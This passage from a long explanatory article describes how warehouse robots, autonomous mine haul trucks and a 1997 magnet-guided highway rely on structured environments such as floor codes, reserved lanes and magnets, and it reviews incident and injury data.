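Any two valid codes differ in exactly four bits, so the minimum distance is 4. Dirt or glare would have to flip four bits to turn one valid code into another, so the code reader can reject any result with one, two or three wrong bits. In general, a set with minimum distance d lets a code reader detect up to d − 1 wrong bits.

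The reader could also try to repair the damage. If it reads 001011, the nearest valid code is 001111, one bit away, and every other code is at least three bits away. But a reader that repairs codes detects fewer errors. If three flipped bits turn 001111 into 000001, a reader that only accepts perfect matches rejects it. A reader that repairs single errors changes it to 000000 and records the robot in the wrong part of the building. Repair also makes a random smudge more likely to pass as a code. Of the 64 possible six-bit patterns, a strict reader accepts 4 and a repairing reader accepts 28.

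A strict reader, which rejects doubtful readings, is usually the better choice for a robot that passes another code a metre later, because the robot loses little by skipping one. Real codes have more bits and can be much safer. AprilTag, a family of square codes widely used in robotics, includes a set of 587 patterns of 36 bits with a minimum distance of 11. A random pattern has roughly one chance in 29 million of exactly matching any of them, even counting all four rotations of the square. Designers have to include the rotated versions when they check the distance between codes, or a robot might mistake one code for another lying on its side and get its heading wrong by 90°.

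A sticker can be intact but in the wrong place, either because a cleaner put it back carelessly or because somebody moved it on purpose. No minimum distance helps in this case, so the robot has to compare the position it reads with the one it estimates from its wheel rotation. If it has driven one metre since the last code and the new code gives a position 30 metres away, it should stop.

### One robot to a cell

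Robots can collide even when their positions are tracked, so central software on a gridded floor usually reserves cells for each robot. The software plans a route as a series of cells and gives the robot exclusive use of the next few. The robot may drive only to the end of its reserved cells. As it moves forward, the software reserves more cells ahead and releases those behind for other robots.

A moving robot needs enough reserved floor to stop in. At 1.5 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 1 m/s every second, it needs 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1) = 1.125 m. If cells are one metre long, it must reserve at least two cells ahead. At half the speed it needs only 28 cm, so one cell is enough. If the robot loses its radio link, it stops within the cells it has already reserved, where there will be no other robot.

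Reserving floor cells can cause traffic jams. Two robots that meet head-on in a narrow lane may each hold the cell the other needs, so neither can move. One-way lanes prevent this but make some journeys longer. Amazon coordinates its robot traffic with a group of AI models called DeepFleet, which the company says has cut travel time by 10%, according to Infobae. BTW Media notes that Amazon's published research tests how well the models predict movements but doesn't include a controlled comparison of travel times.

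The scheme assumes that every robot is where the software has recorded it and that nothing else is on the floor. A product that falls off a shelf violates the second assumption because it takes up space without a reservation. BTW Media describes a project that MIT carried out with Amazon in 2019 on problems such as fallen products, spills, broken-down robots and dirty floor codes. People still have to keep the floor within tested conditions when these problems occur. They may have to close an area much larger than the spill or the stalled robot, which blocks lanes and leaves workers at the edge waiting for shelves.

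### Accidents inside the structured space

Ocado, a British online grocer, uses an even more structured floor than Amazon's. Its robots run on a grid of rails above stacks of storage boxes, which they lift out from above. The rails keep the robots in their lanes, central software directs them, and people normally stay off the grid. On 16 July 2021, three of these robots collided at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, starting a fire.

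Ocado said that the fire had damaged less than 1% of the grid, but the company had to stop work at the site and cancel customers' orders. Two years earlier, a fire that began where a robot was charging had destroyed its warehouse in Andover. Packing robots and plastic boxes tightly saves space, and keeping people out protects them from moving machines, but the same layout lets a fire from a small electrical fault spread to a lot of stock and makes it hard for firefighters to reach. Designers therefore have to limit the damage one collision can do as well as reduce the number of collisions, for instance by adding fire breaks and a way for firefighters to reach the middle of the grid.

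Goods can also fall outside the tested conditions. On 5 December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, which contains the irritant in pepper spray. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures about AI incidents, 24 workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition, and medical staff treated another 30 at the scene. A rule about which products may enter the automated part of the building addresses this risk, which floor codes and reservations do not.

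### Keeping people out, or making them detectable

Amazon protects people mainly by restricting access. The company says only authorised specialists may enter the areas where its Hercules and Titan robots work. Everyone else stays at workstations around the edge, and the robots bring the shelves to them.

People still have to enter the robots' field sometimes. Stubbs and colleagues mention workers who collect fallen items or rubbish, repair equipment, or fetch something from shelves that have become too heavy or unbalanced for a robot to carry. The simplest precaution is to close part of the field to robots before anyone enters. This works well if the worker stays in the closed part, but robots can't use that part for the whole visit.

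The patent proposes a zone that moves with the worker. The worker wears a vest with radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that a nearby reader can detect by radio, and the robots carry the readers. In one version the zone has three layers:

- At the outer edge, for example 10 feet (3 m) from the worker, the robot tries to take another route.
- In the middle layer, it slows down.
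- At the inner edge, for example 5 feet (1.5 m), it stops.

A robot only passing by can therefore make a small detour while the rest of the traffic continues. Amazon later began using a vest like this. The distances in the patent are examples, and Stubbs and colleagues suggest zones of up to 25 feet on large floors with room to spare.

The vest marks its wearer as a person, so the robot doesn't have to recognise people from any angle among rows of shelves. But a robot that detects no tag carries on at full speed, even if the tags have failed or the worker left the vest on a hook. Stubbs and colleagues address failed tags by adding more of them, since each costs less than a dollar, and by having each robot check its reader against tags on its own body, but neither measure protects a worker who isn't wearing the vest.

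How often the robot checks for tags also matters. The patent gives once a second and once every half-second as examples. If a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s meets a worker walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, they close a gap of 3.1 m in one second, slightly more than the 10 feet (3.05 m) at which the reader typically detects a tag. A robot that checks once a second might therefore not react before it reached the worker. Checking every half-second would leave about 1.5 m for braking.

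Another design in the same patent can stop robots when the system loses track of a worker. The worker pushes a cart whose cameras read the floor codes and report its position to a server, which keeps robots away from it. A physical strap or short-range radio link tethers the worker to the cart. If the tether breaks, the system may stop every robot in the area or even in the building. This is safer than the vest when something fails, but a worker who walks off to pick up a box can stop all the robots in the warehouse. To avoid that, Stubbs and colleagues suggest adding a second way of locating people and training staff to stay near their carts.

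Another proposal is to separate safety from traffic planning. A dedicated server with its own network would track people and robots. Its stop commands would override any instruction from the computer that assigns deliveries, so the need to keep shelves moving would not affect whether a robot brakes for a person.

Hercules, which steers by floor codes, also has a forward-facing 3D camera that, according to Amazon, distinguishes people from shelves and other robots. Its safety therefore no longer depends entirely on the access rule.

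### What happened to injuries

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones and found 40% fewer severe injuries at the robotic sites but 77% more non-severe ones.

The data covered more than 140 US warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, a summary of the 2023 working paper. Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era* gives 2019 as the final year of data in the published version.

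Severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) lists sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems among the non-severe injuries, which often led to lighter duties but no time off. These non-severe injuries rose most in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase to a faster pace of work. They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, who often found the robotic sites less exhausting but said targets there were sometimes two or three times as high.

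The likely mechanism of injury is repetitive movement. Pickers who used to walk the aisles now stand still while robots bring shelves to them, so they reach and twist much more often. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a New York Times report that targets rose from around 100 items an hour to 300–400. According to BTW Media, a US Senate committee reported that an internal Amazon study had put the upper limit at 1,940 movements in a ten-hour shift. At 300 items an hour and one movement per item, a worker would pass that limit after about six and a half hours. Amazon disputes the committee's interpretation of the study.

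Other comparisons seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. Between 2016 and 2019, the rate of serious injuries was 50% higher at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without, according to an analysis by Reveal, an investigative news organisation, reported by Engadget. The conflict may come partly from different definitions of "serious". The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions that also found more injuries at robotic sites, counts an injury as serious if the worker misses work or moves to light duty, according to International Business Times' *How Safe Is It To Work At Amazon Warehouses?* Many of those injuries would count as non-severe in the study by Burtch and colleagues.

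With their percentages, a 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in non-severe ones, the total rises whenever conventional warehouses have more than about half as many non-severe injuries as severe ones. For the total to rise by 50%, conventional warehouses would need more than three times as many non-severe injuries as severe ones. So the difference in definitions can easily explain why one comparison shows an improvement and another a deterioration, but it explains the full 50% increase in Reveal's comparison only if light-duty injuries were already much more common than those that kept people off work.

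Amazon states that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of injuries that employers must record and of injuries that led to lost working time. None of these comparisons assigned robots to warehouses at random, and robotic buildings may be newer, handle different goods or have different staffing. The study by Burtch and colleagues is the best available evidence because it separates the two kinds of injury and examines why they moved in opposite directions. Its results suggest that a marked field can protect people from heavy work but still hurt them through the pace it sets for those working at its edge. Slower targets and job rotation would address this harm, but better robot navigation would not.

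### Robots that navigate without floor codes

Robots that navigate by floor codes can go only where someone has stuck the codes down. Older guided carts are even more limited. Ackerman's *What's Going On With Amazon's "High-Tech" Warehouse Robots?* described an Amazon cart called Kermit that followed magnetic tape and used tags along the route to adjust its speed and course. It could not move even a couple of feet sideways to pass an obstacle. By then, Ackerman wrote, nearly every other maker of mobile robots had replaced such tape with maps of the building's existing features.

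A robot of this kind carries a map of walls, pillars and other fixed objects. As it drives, it measures the distances to its surroundings, often with lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses. It then finds the position on the map that best fits the measurements. If it estimates from its wheel rotations that it is 4.0 m from a wall, but the laser measures 4.2 m, it moves its estimated position 20 cm farther from the wall.

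Robots that navigate by laser can misjudge their position when people rearrange a warehouse. If someone leaves a row of pallets half a metre deep against a wall 4.2 m away, the laser measures 3.7 m, and a robot that relied on the wall alone would place itself half a metre too close to it. The software has to compare many features and ignore those that disagree with the rest. Printed codes avoid this problem because each has its own identity, whereas a laser can't easily distinguish one flat surface from another.

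Once the robot leaves the closed field, it must identify what is in its way as well as find its position. Chain Store Age's *Amazon pilots self-navigating robots in fulfillment centers* describes how Amazon's researchers collected thousands of images from the robots' cameras, then outlined and labelled each object. They used these images to train a model that labels everything in view. The robot can then treat a pillar as fixed and give a person more room than it gives a rubbish bin. At the time, Amazon was still working on a model to predict where people would walk.

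Proteus, announced in 2022, was Amazon's first robot to work freely among people. It moves carts that can weigh almost 400 kg. In June 2026, Amazon reported that Proteus was working at 25 fulfilment centres in the United States, only in the dock areas where carts wait to be loaded onto trucks. That is a small part of an operation with robots in more than 300 buildings. Although Proteus works without floor codes, its job is still structured, because every cart has the same shape and the robot always grips it in the same way.

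The next version of Proteus is meant to work anywhere in a site and to take instructions in ordinary language. Amazon was testing it in its laboratories in June 2026 and planned to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Working in more of the building will add to the conditions Amazon has to test, such as ramps, doorways and people carrying boxes that hide their faces. Amazon will also have to test spoken instructions, because a robot that misunderstands one could deliver a cart to the wrong place even if it drives without error.

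In December 2026, Amazon announced FAR-1, an AI model that helps robots interpret camera images, including in very cluttered spaces. It was running on about 500 robots, and the company planned a tenfold increase in 2027, according to Infobae's *Amazon presentó FAR-1, una IA para robots* (2026). Amazon did not disclose what those robots do or where they operate. Amazon says the model answers a question about a new image in under 200 milliseconds. In 200 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s and a person walking towards it would come about 60 cm closer together. That is fast enough for planning a route, but a robot should be able to brake without waiting for the model's answer. BTW Media likewise says of DeepFleet that stopping has to work even when a learned prediction is wrong.

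Robots that carry shelves out of storage still depend on the marked field, and so do many of the newer robots that handle individual items. Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch, picks products from crowded shelves after a drive unit has brought them to its station. In a trial that BTW Media describes, Amazon assigned it 6,561 requests between January and March 2025. It attempted 5,157 and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of its attempts but 71.5% of the requests. When the software found no safe way to take an item, it could pass the request to a person because drive units on the field could carry the same shelves to a worker.

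Storage areas are also hard to navigate by natural features. The shelves look alike and block a low robot's view of the walls, and the robots keep moving the shelves, so a map of them would soon be out of date. The floor doesn't move, so it is a good place for the markers.

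## Driverless trucks on mine roads

Unlike a warehouse floor, the floor of an open pit changes every day as miners dig it up. Excavators in the pit load haul trucks, which can weigh 400 tonnes or more when full. The trucks carry ore to a crusher and waste rock to a dump. As the pit deepens and the dumps grow, the mine keeps building new roads and closing old ones. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick's NIOSH-funded report, *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (2023), the first commercial fleets of driverless trucks started work on such roads in Chile and Australia in 2008.

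One company controls the whole mine, as in a factory or warehouse. But it can't keep rain off the roads, and it still needs people to drive water carts, graders and pickup trucks on them.

### Preparing the ground and the map

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's mining regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends that mine planners match the surface, slope and layout of roads to the truck system manufacturer's requirements. Engineers commonly make a two-way haul road about three and a half times as wide as the largest truck. For trucks 9 m wide, that is 31.5 m, which leaves 4.5 m between two passing trucks and 4.5 m between each truck and the edge of the road. Ramps usually climb about one metre in ten.

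Bulldozers line the haul road's open edges with berms, ridges of earth and rock that Australian miners call windrows. These can hold back a truck that drifts towards a drop. Other berms separate the road from places where people work.

Surveyors measure the roads, berms and piles, and staff use the measurements to build a digital map and draw the trucks' lanes on it. A truck finds its position by satellite and follows its lane, while lasers and radar look for obstacles. If the sensors detect an object, the truck stops until a person checks the object and clears the truck to continue. Pascoe (2023) found that building the map and clearing detected objects had become part of the work that automation left for people.

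The mine also closes off the area where the trucks drive themselves. ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous mining machines, calls this the autonomous operating zone. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline for mines in New South Wales, calls for controls on both entry and exit, because a truck that leaves the zone can meet people who have no warning of it. The Western Australian code recommends controlled entry points, signs and protection around the perimeter, and suggests separate roads for light vehicles.

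Drivers who enter the area where the driverless trucks operate need a permit and a vehicle with a location unit. The unit broadcasts the vehicle's position, and a screen in the cab shows where the driverless trucks are and where they are about to go. A vehicle without a unit may enter only behind an escort that has one. The location unit does the same job as the tagged vest in a warehouse.

### How a truck claims a stretch of road

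Once a truck has a destination, such as an excavator or a dump, the control software reserves the next stretch of its lane, much as warehouse software reserves floor cells for a robot. Screens in staffed vehicles show the reserved stretch as a line in front of the truck, called the permission line. If the software can't extend the line, the truck stops before the line ends. The truck also brakes if a staffed vehicle gets in its way or it loses contact with the control system.

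As in a warehouse, the stretch of road reserved for a truck must be at least as long as its stopping distance, but that distance is hard to know when the road has just been watered.

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) reports that failures to give way between haul trucks dropped to zero under this system at the mine studied. But a person driving a water cart can still cross a permission line. For staffed vehicles, the line is only an access rule, and it works if the driver looks at the screen, reads it correctly and gives way.

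### The safety record

Pascoe, McGough and Jansz collected 998 haul-truck incidents from one Western Australian mine over the financial years 2014 to 2018, while the company was replacing its drivers. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine and report that the incident rate fell by more than 90%, from 590 to 51 per million truck hours.

The direction of that change is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The yearly rates were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, so almost all of the fall came in the last year. Pascoe and colleagues also report averages over the whole period, which were 968 incidents per million hours for staffed trucks and 866 for driverless ones. These figures can't all be right, because the two averages imply an overall rate of at least 866 and the yearly rates imply one of at most 858. If the averages are correct, driverless trucks had only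 11% fewer incidents per hour.

The word "incident" also covers very different events. The largest category for staffed trucks was driver injuries. There were 136, many of them to backs, shoulders and necks from hours in a jolting seat. The driverless trucks' records contain three injuries, all to technicians. Of the 432 driverless incidents, 190 were trucks straying out of their lanes and another 135 were the system detecting a possible collision. Counting these successful detections as incidents makes the driverless trucks look worse than they were.

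Staff had filed a significant share of the driverless incidents as financial matters, and the researchers found them only after widening their search beyond health and safety. A company that counts only its safety reports could therefore overestimate the benefit of removing drivers. The study covers only one mine, and the researchers had to classify many events from short written descriptions.

Comparisons limited to collisions favour driverless trucks more strongly. Rio Tinto, another large mining company, recorded about 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its staffed ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, so other differences between countries may explain part of the gap. BHP reported 75% fewer collisions at Jimblebar than at its mines without autonomous trucks. Both companies reported their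 own figures, and neither assigned the technology to mines at random. Still, better roads or training at the Australian sites probably don't account for all of Rio Tinto's tenfold difference.

The causes of incidents also changed. Lapses in the driver's awareness were the most common hazard for staffed trucks at Jimblebar, while the most common for driverless trucks was the condition of the road, which accounted for 27% of incidents.

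### Two common ways to fail

The Western Australian regulator publishes short summaries of serious and potentially serious incidents. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, analysed the 53 summaries that involved autonomous haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. Just over half described one of two types of incident. In 18, a staffed vehicle crossed a truck's permission line and the truck braked; seven of these ended in a collision. In another ten, a truck lost traction on a wet road.

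The rest are more varied. Lightning struck one truck and burst a tyre. In another case, a technician on board accidentally switched a truck to manual mode, and 15 seconds later it mounted a berm. The summaries describe how the trucks fail but don't include the hours they worked, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

Several conflicts between driverless trucks and staffed vehicles involved the map screen meant to help drivers avoid the trucks. One night in June 2019, a lighting tower shone into the windscreen of a water cart as it approached a junction. The driver checked the screen, misread the position of a driverless truck and stopped three metres from it. In an earlier case, the screen was between the front seats, so the driver had to look away from the road to use it. That vehicle and a driverless truck stopped about four metres apart.

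Other drivers may come to rely on the trucks to brake for them. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through a junction less than 10 m in front of a truck that had the right of way. The driver did not stop or report it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably expected the truck to stop, and note that the same behaviour on a slippery road could kill someone.

Many underground mines use semi-autonomous loaders, and they usually avoid most of these conflicts by keeping all pedestrians and other vehicles out of the loaders' zone. A remote operator fills each loader, which then drives itself to the dump. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries involving these loaders, and they credit the isolation for at least part of that record. In some cases, however, somebody has started the machines while people were elsewhere in the closed area.

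Surface mines can't separate people and machines so completely, because graders have to repair the road and staff have to inspect it. In some jobs, a person works within metres of the machine. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019, an excavator was clearing rock behind a row of semi-autonomous bulldozers. It drove past the end of the berm that separated it from them and into the path of one bulldozer, which reversed into it and kept pushing towards its programmed coordinates for about 14 seconds. The excavator's operator was unhurt. A rule prohibited the excavator from going there, but no collision-avoidance system was operating, and the remote operator was dealing with a fault on a different bulldozer.

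### A junction that existed only in the software

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how, in August 2014, an autonomous truck hit a water cart during a night shift at an open pit. The control room had directed the truck to turn right at a junction and drive round a loop so that it would arrive under an excavator's bucket. Staff had drawn the loop in the control system and released it for use, but nobody had put up signs, marked the junction, or told the drivers what it was for.

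A water cart was approaching from the opposite direction. A screen in the cart could show the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of the turn and took evasive action too late. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h when it detected the cart in its path, and it could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

At 40 km/h a truck covers 11 m every second. If the cart was approaching at the same speed, a 50 m gap between them would have closed in a little over two seconds, and the truck would have had to react and brake within that time. The truck's sensors were therefore a poor substitute for a sign warning the cart's driver well before the junction.

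The truck was following a lane it had permission to use. Testing the truck would not have revealed the fault, which was a mismatch between the digital map and the markings on the ground. WorkSafe Western Australia blamed inadequate procedures for planning roads and assigning them in the control system. One remedy is to keep a new lane locked in the software until someone on site confirms that the signs and road edges are in place and the drivers know about them. The following year's code of practice lists failure to turn a virtual intersection into a real one among the risks mines should consider.

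The industry also improved the trucks. Pascoe and colleagues describe software, introduced in Western Australia after the collision, that predicts where staffed vehicles are heading so that a truck can slow down earlier. This helps if a driver misses a sign, but the software can only predict from the vehicle's movement, so it cannot distinguish a driver who doesn't know about a junction from any other driver going straight on.

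The digital map can also be wrong when the ground is properly marked. In May 2018, staff incorrectly updated the software boundary that an autonomous drilling rig followed. The rig drove across a correctly placed line of traffic cones into an area where people were drilling, and stopped about 15 m from a staffed rig after workers called the control room.

Earth piles and berms cause a similar problem because they appear and disappear between surveys. At Jimblebar, trucks reversed over berms that nobody had added to the map. A truck would detect the berm and stop, but a technician using the control system might see nothing on the map, assume a false alarm and clear the truck to continue. In those cases the check made matters worse, because the technician relied on an outdated map to overrule a correct detection. Looking at a camera image or visiting the spot would have been a better check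 because neither depends on the survey.

Closures also depend on the map. When people need to work in a loading area, somebody in a light vehicle locks it virtually so that trucks stay out. Pascoe and colleagues found cases where the person forgot to lock the area or didn't press the button properly, and the trucks drove in. A physical gate would show people at the site that the area was closed, but the closure would still have to be entered in the truck's software.

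### Rain at Jimblebar

Two autonomous trucks collided at Jimblebar at about 11 pm on March 16, 2019, after heavy rain. The empty truck was travelling at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h, according to BHP's account in *BHP blames heavy rains autonomous trucks crash*. The regulator reported that the empty truck lost traction, left its lane and entered the path of the loaded one, in a summary that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce. There were no people nearby and no injuries.

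The permission system had kept the two trucks' lanes apart, but this worked only if the trucks could stay in them. Rain changed the friction between tyre and road, and the map did not show the change.

A calculation for a different slide shows how much this matters. In July 2017, an empty autonomous truck was driving down a 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. It left its lane and came to rest against a berm. On a slope of angle θ, a truck that brakes as hard as the surface allows slows down at a rate of

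a = g × (μ cos θ − sin θ)

where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the grip, the largest braking force divided by the force pressing the tyres onto the road. The braking distance is v² ÷ 2a. The grip values below are invented, but the slope and the higher speed come from the incident.

| Surface | Speed | Grip μ | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 47 km/h | 0.5 | 23 m |
| Wet | 47 km/h | 0.2 | 113 m |
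| Wet | 20 km/h | 0.2 | 21 m |

At the same speed, a truck's braking distance is almost five times as long on the wet ramp as on the dry one. Slowing to 20 km/h brings it back to about the dry distance. If the coefficient of friction falls below about 0.12, the brakes can't hold the truck against gravity at any speed, so the mine has to stop trucks before they reach the ramp.

The trucks that Pascoe and colleagues studied couldn't detect a wet road in advance, whereas a human driver can see rain, feel the wheels slip and warn colleagues by radio. The trucks relied on traction control, which responds only once the wheels are slipping, and on staff to set a lower speed limit for the affected area. Until they did, the software kept assigning speeds suited to a dry road.

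Early in the Jimblebar programme, the limit itself caused trucks to brake sharply from 60 km/h when they reached a 20 km/h zone, and some left their lanes. Wet roads made this worse. Mines can avoid the problem by lowering the limit in steps before the slippery stretch.

AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reports that after the 2019 collision, the regulator stressed that system operators must make sound decisions and that someone must verify local conditions. Some of those operators work in Perth, far from the mines they control, so they depend on people in the pit to report the state of the road. The operators are also busy. One told researchers that each operator looked after about 25 trucks on average, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite observations of operators working up to six hours without a break. A rule that depends on an operator noticing rain at one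 end of a pit is therefore weak protection. Rain gauges and reports of wheel slip from the first truck on each ramp could trigger the limit automatically.

A mine can control some of the water on its roads. Water carts spray haul roads to keep down dust, and investigators of the 2017 slide initially found overwatering on the ramp. Better drainage and a limit on spraying would keep more of the road within tested conditions. A fence or permit cannot keep out rain, and in February 2020 one truck rear-ended another on a pit ramp after rain. The mine can exclude heavy rain from the trucks' operational design domain (ODD), but it still has to detect the rain and stop the trucks safely.

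### Stopping and starting again

Stopping on a slope can be difficult. In February 2016, an autonomous truck slid out of its lane on a freshly watered road, corrected its path and stayed in the lane for about 45 m. When it strayed again, it braked hard, slid another 20 m and stopped about 4 m outside the lane. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest that emergency braking may not be the best response to a slide, although the trucks in this and other incidents behaved as their designers intended.

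The trucks also stop when they lose their radio link, and lost links contributed to 38 incidents at Jimblebar. If a truck loses coverage on a wet bend, it can brake suddenly and slide. Mines therefore need wireless coverage along the whole route, with backup equipment, as part of the structured environment.

Driverless trucks can also be dangerous when an outage ends. In December 2019, a communications trailer failed at a Western Australian mine and two trucks stopped, as their protocol required. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how both trucks drove forward as operators tried to board them and recover them by hand. Workers had switched off the location units that projected a safety zone around nearby light vehicles, and once the zone disappeared, the trucks returned to autonomous mode. The trucks could not detect a person about to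 climb aboard, and the operators had missed the lights showing which mode the trucks were in. One operator braked from the cab and the other stepped out of the way.

The operators needed a way to lock the trucks in a stopped state before approaching them, just as a padlocked power switch keeps a factory robot off. At Goonyella, a coal mine in Queensland, an autonomous truck later collided with an excavator. The inspectorate found no defect in the equipment but advised mines to review how they restart after communications outages, according to *Implications autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly.

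On November 12, 2026, an autonomous Caterpillar truck at the Centinela copper mine in northern Chile left the road and fell down a drop just after losing contact with the control system. Nobody was hurt. Investigators have not established that the lost link caused the fall, according to Diario El Zonda's *Un camión sin conductor cayó en una mina de Antofagasta*. A truck that loses its link should stop within its lane without a command from a remote operator. Investigators therefore have to explain why any automatic stop and any berm at the edge failed to keep the truck on the road.

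### Fleets and rules in 2026

Mines around the world had 1,070 autonomous haul trucks in 2022, including 706 in Australia. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. In 2025, the Yimin coal mine in northern China introduced a fleet of 100 electric trucks without driver's cabs, according to SlashGear's *These AI-Driven Trucks Are Doing A Lot More Than Just Moving Coal*. Centinela started a new pit with six autonomous trucks in February 2026 and aimed for 26 by the end of the year.

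Smaller mines are converting trucks they already own. In July 2026, six converted Komatsu trucks began working without safety drivers at a gold mine in Western Australia, on the day shift only, according to EACON Mining Technology's *EACON's autonomous truck fleet begins day-shift mining ops* (2026). Starting in daylight limits the range of conditions the trucks encounter while the site team learns to supervise them.

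The main international standard is still the 2019 edition of ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining*, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. It covers the supporting systems and infrastructure as well as the machines. This broad scope is appropriate because failures in driverless truck systems often begin with a map, a radio link or a road.

Western Australia still publishes its 2015 code for autonomous mining. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* criticised the code for offering little on heavy rain beyond a general suggestion to stop work in bad weather. The code lists sliding as a risk but doesn't set a level of rain or grip at which trucks must slow down. WorkSafe Western Australia's broader code, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, includes principles for designing haul roads and standards for maintaining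 them.

The New South Wales guideline focuses more on checking that protections still work. Under the guideline, mines should identify the controls whose failure would greatly increase the risk, verify them routinely and consider changes in the weather. State law also requires mines to report any loss of control of an autonomous earthmoving machine. Reports of slides in which nobody was hurt can help other mines fix their roads before a truck slides into a staffed vehicle.

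Some newer operations are relaxing the separation between driverless and staffed trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a mine that needed to convert 82 trucks and ran both kinds together during the conversion, because its road network was too complex for separate fleets. The software treats the staffed trucks as if they were autonomous, which lets it plan traffic for a single fleet, but their drivers still have to follow the plan.

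## Roads and lanes adapted to automated vehicles

A highway authority can dig up, paint and fence a road much as a mining company can, but unlike the company, it doesn't choose the vehicles on the road or train their drivers. In the 1990s, American engineers tried to work around this limit by reserving a lane for cars that steered themselves along a line of magnets.

In 1991, Congress called for an automated road or test track by 1997. A consortium of nine organisations, including General Motors and the University of California, held a public demonstration on August 7–10, 1997, on 7.6 miles (12.2 km) of carpool lanes on Interstate 15, north of San Diego. The planners picked that stretch because it was fairly new and had an unusual traffic pattern, with lanes that reversed direction during the day, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Project Begins to Test ‘Driver-less’ Freeway System*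 (1996).

Eight Buicks drove in a platoon, or close-packed column, 6.5 m apart at up to full highway speed. They stayed within three inches (7.6 cm) of the lane's centre, according to *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways* by California PATH, the university programme that designed the platoon.

### Finding the lane from a magnetic field

Workers surveyed each position, drilled a hole, stood a magnet in it and sealed it with epoxy. The magnets were 2–3 cm across and about 10 cm long. California PATH gives the spacing as 4 feet (1.2 m), while Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau (1997), in *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration*, give 1.4 m. Stumpf (2023), in *Early Driverless Cars Used Underground Magnets to Test in California*, puts the total at 92,778 magnets. Two lanes at 4-foot spacing would need only about 20,000 holes, so this figure probably counts the one-inch pieces that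 workers stacked in each hole, usually four at a time.

Magnetometers under the car's front and rear bumpers measure the magnets' field. *Evaluation of Magnetic Markers as a Position Reference System* (Chan and Tan, 2003) reports that, for a sensor 27 cm above a magnet, the vertical part of the field is strongest directly over the magnet, at about 750 milligauss (mG), and falls to zero about 40 cm to the side. The sideways part is zero over the magnet, peaks at about 300 mG some 15 cm out, and has opposite signs on the left and right.

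A standard physical model, the magnetic dipole, reproduces this pattern well. When the sensor is level with the magnet,

vertical field = M × (2h² − x²) ÷ (h² + x²)^(5/2)

sideways field = M × 3hx ÷ (h² + x²)^(5/2)

where x is the sideways offset, h is the sensor's height above the middle of the magnet, and M is the magnet's strength. If r is the sideways reading divided by the vertical one, the offset is

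x = h × (√(9 + 8r²) − 3) ÷ 2r

Suppose the sensor is 32 cm above the middle of the magnet and reads 565 mG vertically and 279 mG sideways. The ratio of the sideways reading to the vertical one is then 0.49, which means the car is 10 cm off the line. On a real road, the sensor's height changes as the car bounces, so the computer needs both readings to work out the height and the offset. The PATH researchers did this by comparing the readings with tables they had measured at several heights.

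The Earth's field is about 500 mG, as large as the signal, and the part each sensor picks up changes as the car turns. The computer can estimate this background from the readings midway between magnets and subtract it. Errors in the estimate matter more when the sensor is far from the line. In the dipole model, overestimating the vertical background by 50 mG shifts the calculated position by about 1 cm if the true offset is 10 cm, but by about 8 cm if it is 30 cm. Mounting three sensors 30 cm apart, as on one PATH test vehicle, limits this error because one of them is within 15 cm of the magnet even if the car is 45 cm off the line.

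Steel in bridges also distorts the magnetic field. On bridges, the researchers used neodymium magnets, which were a quarter the length of the ordinary magnets but produced more than three times the field.

### Reading messages from the magnets

Each magnet also carries one bit of information, because workers can install it with either its north or south pole facing up. Turning a magnet over reverses the sign of both the vertical and sideways readings. Their ratio stays the same, so the car can read the bit and still measure the offset.

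Eight magnets in a row can encode 2⁸ = 256 different messages. Spaced 1.2 m apart, they take up 8.4 m of road, which a car at 65 mph (105 km/h) crosses in about 0.3 seconds. The I-15 magnets encoded upcoming bends and places where lanes merged or split, according to *Coding Of Road Information For Automated Highways*.

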